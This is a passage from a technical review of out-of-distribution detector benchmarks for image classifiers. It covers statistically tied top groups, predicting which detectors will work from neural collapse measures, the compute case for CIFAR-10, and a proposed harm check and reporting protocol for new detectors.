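The benchmark reports groups of detectors that a statistical test can't distinguish, rather than a single winner. It ranks all the detectors under each test condition and checks every pair for a significant difference in average rank. Suppose A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, but only the difference between A and C is significant. Then A and B form the top group, and B and C form another. These groups average 2.5 detectors with AUGRC, the error measure that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use, and 4.1 with FPR95. The benchmark doesn't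 correct the pairwise tests for the large number of comparisons. With a correction, every top group keeps its original members but may gain others, so a detector's absence from a group is weaker evidence than its presence.

On the VGG-13s, energy and the largest logit were most often in the top group for near sets. For mid and far sets, the cosine to the nearest weight vector and fDBD, the score based on class boundaries, were more often at the top. The transformers had different winners, mainly detectors that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions typical of the training data. Some of these differences disappeared when the datasets were split only into near and far. For the transformers on CIFAR-100, eight detectors tied on far sets under this two-way split, while the three-way split gave one clear winner for mid sets and two for far sets.

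Results for the Mahalanobis score on features of length one also change with scale. It beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons but rarely reached a top group. In additional tests on ImageNet, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

### Predicting which detectors will work

If rankings depend on a network's features, measuring those features might help in choosing a detector. For every pair of training conditions, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared the difference in neural collapse with the difference in detector rankings. These differences were correlated, at 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the network and training method. The correlation remained after they controlled for ID performance, so it doesn't just reflect how well each network had learned its classes.

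Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a small logistic regression for each detector, which uses eight measures of neural collapse to predict the probability that the detector belongs to the top group. All detectors with a probability above 50% go on a shortlist. They trained the regressions on data from the VGG-13s and applied them unchanged to ResNet-18s. Choosing the shortlist required no OOD data for the ResNet-18s.

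The measure of success is the regret, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist $\hat{C}$ and the best of all detectors $M$:

$$R = \min_{m \in \hat{C}} \text{AUGRC}_m - \min_{m \in M} \text{AUGRC}_m$$

| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

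Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise the comparison with the last column, which shows a 55% to 80% reduction in regret. That comparison favours the shortlist, which contains about eight of the 22 detectors and is scored by whichever performs best. Random shortlists account for more than half of the reduction in each group. Compared with random shortlists, the prediction lowers regret by 36% for near and mid sets and by 65% for far sets, which is still a real improvement. A user must then choose among eight detectors, and the method provides no way to do that without OOD data.

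The predictions work only between closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. Training the regressions on transformers from other datasets didn't help, and the predictions failed on far out-of-distribution datasets for classifiers built on self-supervised features. Even between VGG-13 and ResNet-18, the predicted shortlist was no better than a random one when it was limited to detectors that use the output layer. The size of the gain also depends on how one normalises the within-class measure of collapse. For now, the method is more useful as evidence that detector rankings follow the features than as a way to choose a detector.

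### A use for small benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is still worth using, even though it can't predict the ranking on ImageNet, mainly because it requires much less computation. One pass of a CIFAR-10 image through a ResNet-18 takes about 0.56 billion multiplications, while one pass of an ImageNet image through a ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion. Training the ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images therefore takes roughly 170 times as much computation as training the ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000.

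Small datasets make it practical to train networks with enough different random seeds to detect a small effect, and to run experiments that need many new networks, such as varying the degree of collapse or leaving out classes. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, by contrast, mostly come from one pretrained network.

Limited compute is a stronger reason to test only on CIFAR-10 when a method changes how the network is trained. A post-hoc detector can run on public ImageNet networks, and Krumpl and colleagues found 56 such networks for a single architecture, so there is little excuse for testing a post-hoc score only on CIFAR-10.

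A sensible role for CIFAR-10 is to check that a method does no harm. The comparison should be with the score that the method modifies, on the same classifiers. Let $\bar{D}$ be the average change in AUROC over $n$ classifiers, $s_D$ its standard deviation, and $m$ the largest loss that would be acceptable, fixed in advance. The method passes if

$$\bar{D} - t_{n-1}\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}} > -m.$$

If a method loses 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across classifiers, and the acceptable loss is 0.5, then six classifiers give a 95% interval for the change of −0.31 to 0.11, and the method passes. With three classifiers, the interval is −0.60 to 0.40, and the method fails because a loss greater than 0.5 can't be ruled out. The test images add further error that these intervals don't include.

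A full report on a new detector could then follow these steps:

1. Fix the detector's constants without using any of the OOD test sets, and give the rule for choosing them on a new ID dataset.
2. Run the harm check on CIFAR-10 with at least six classifiers, and on a second architecture if the method changes the activations.
3. Measure the gain on ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K, using networks from several training recipes and at least one transformer.
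4. Report AUROC and FPR95 for every OOD set, including one with new classes in a familiar style. Give results for correctly classified ID images separately.
5. Compare gains across datasets in $d'$ if the question is about the strength of the method, and in FPR95 if it is about errors in use.
6. Name the detectors that are statistically tied with the best one on each dataset, and leave any average over datasets out of the headline.

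ASH would fail the second step on OpenOOD's ResNet-18, where it scores 12.6 points below plain energy, but pass on the DenseNet-101, where it scores half a point above. SCALE would also fail on the ResNet-18, by four points. These failures are a reason to state which networks a detector suits and to check a new network's feature norms before using the detector there, but not to reject a detector that does well on ImageNet.
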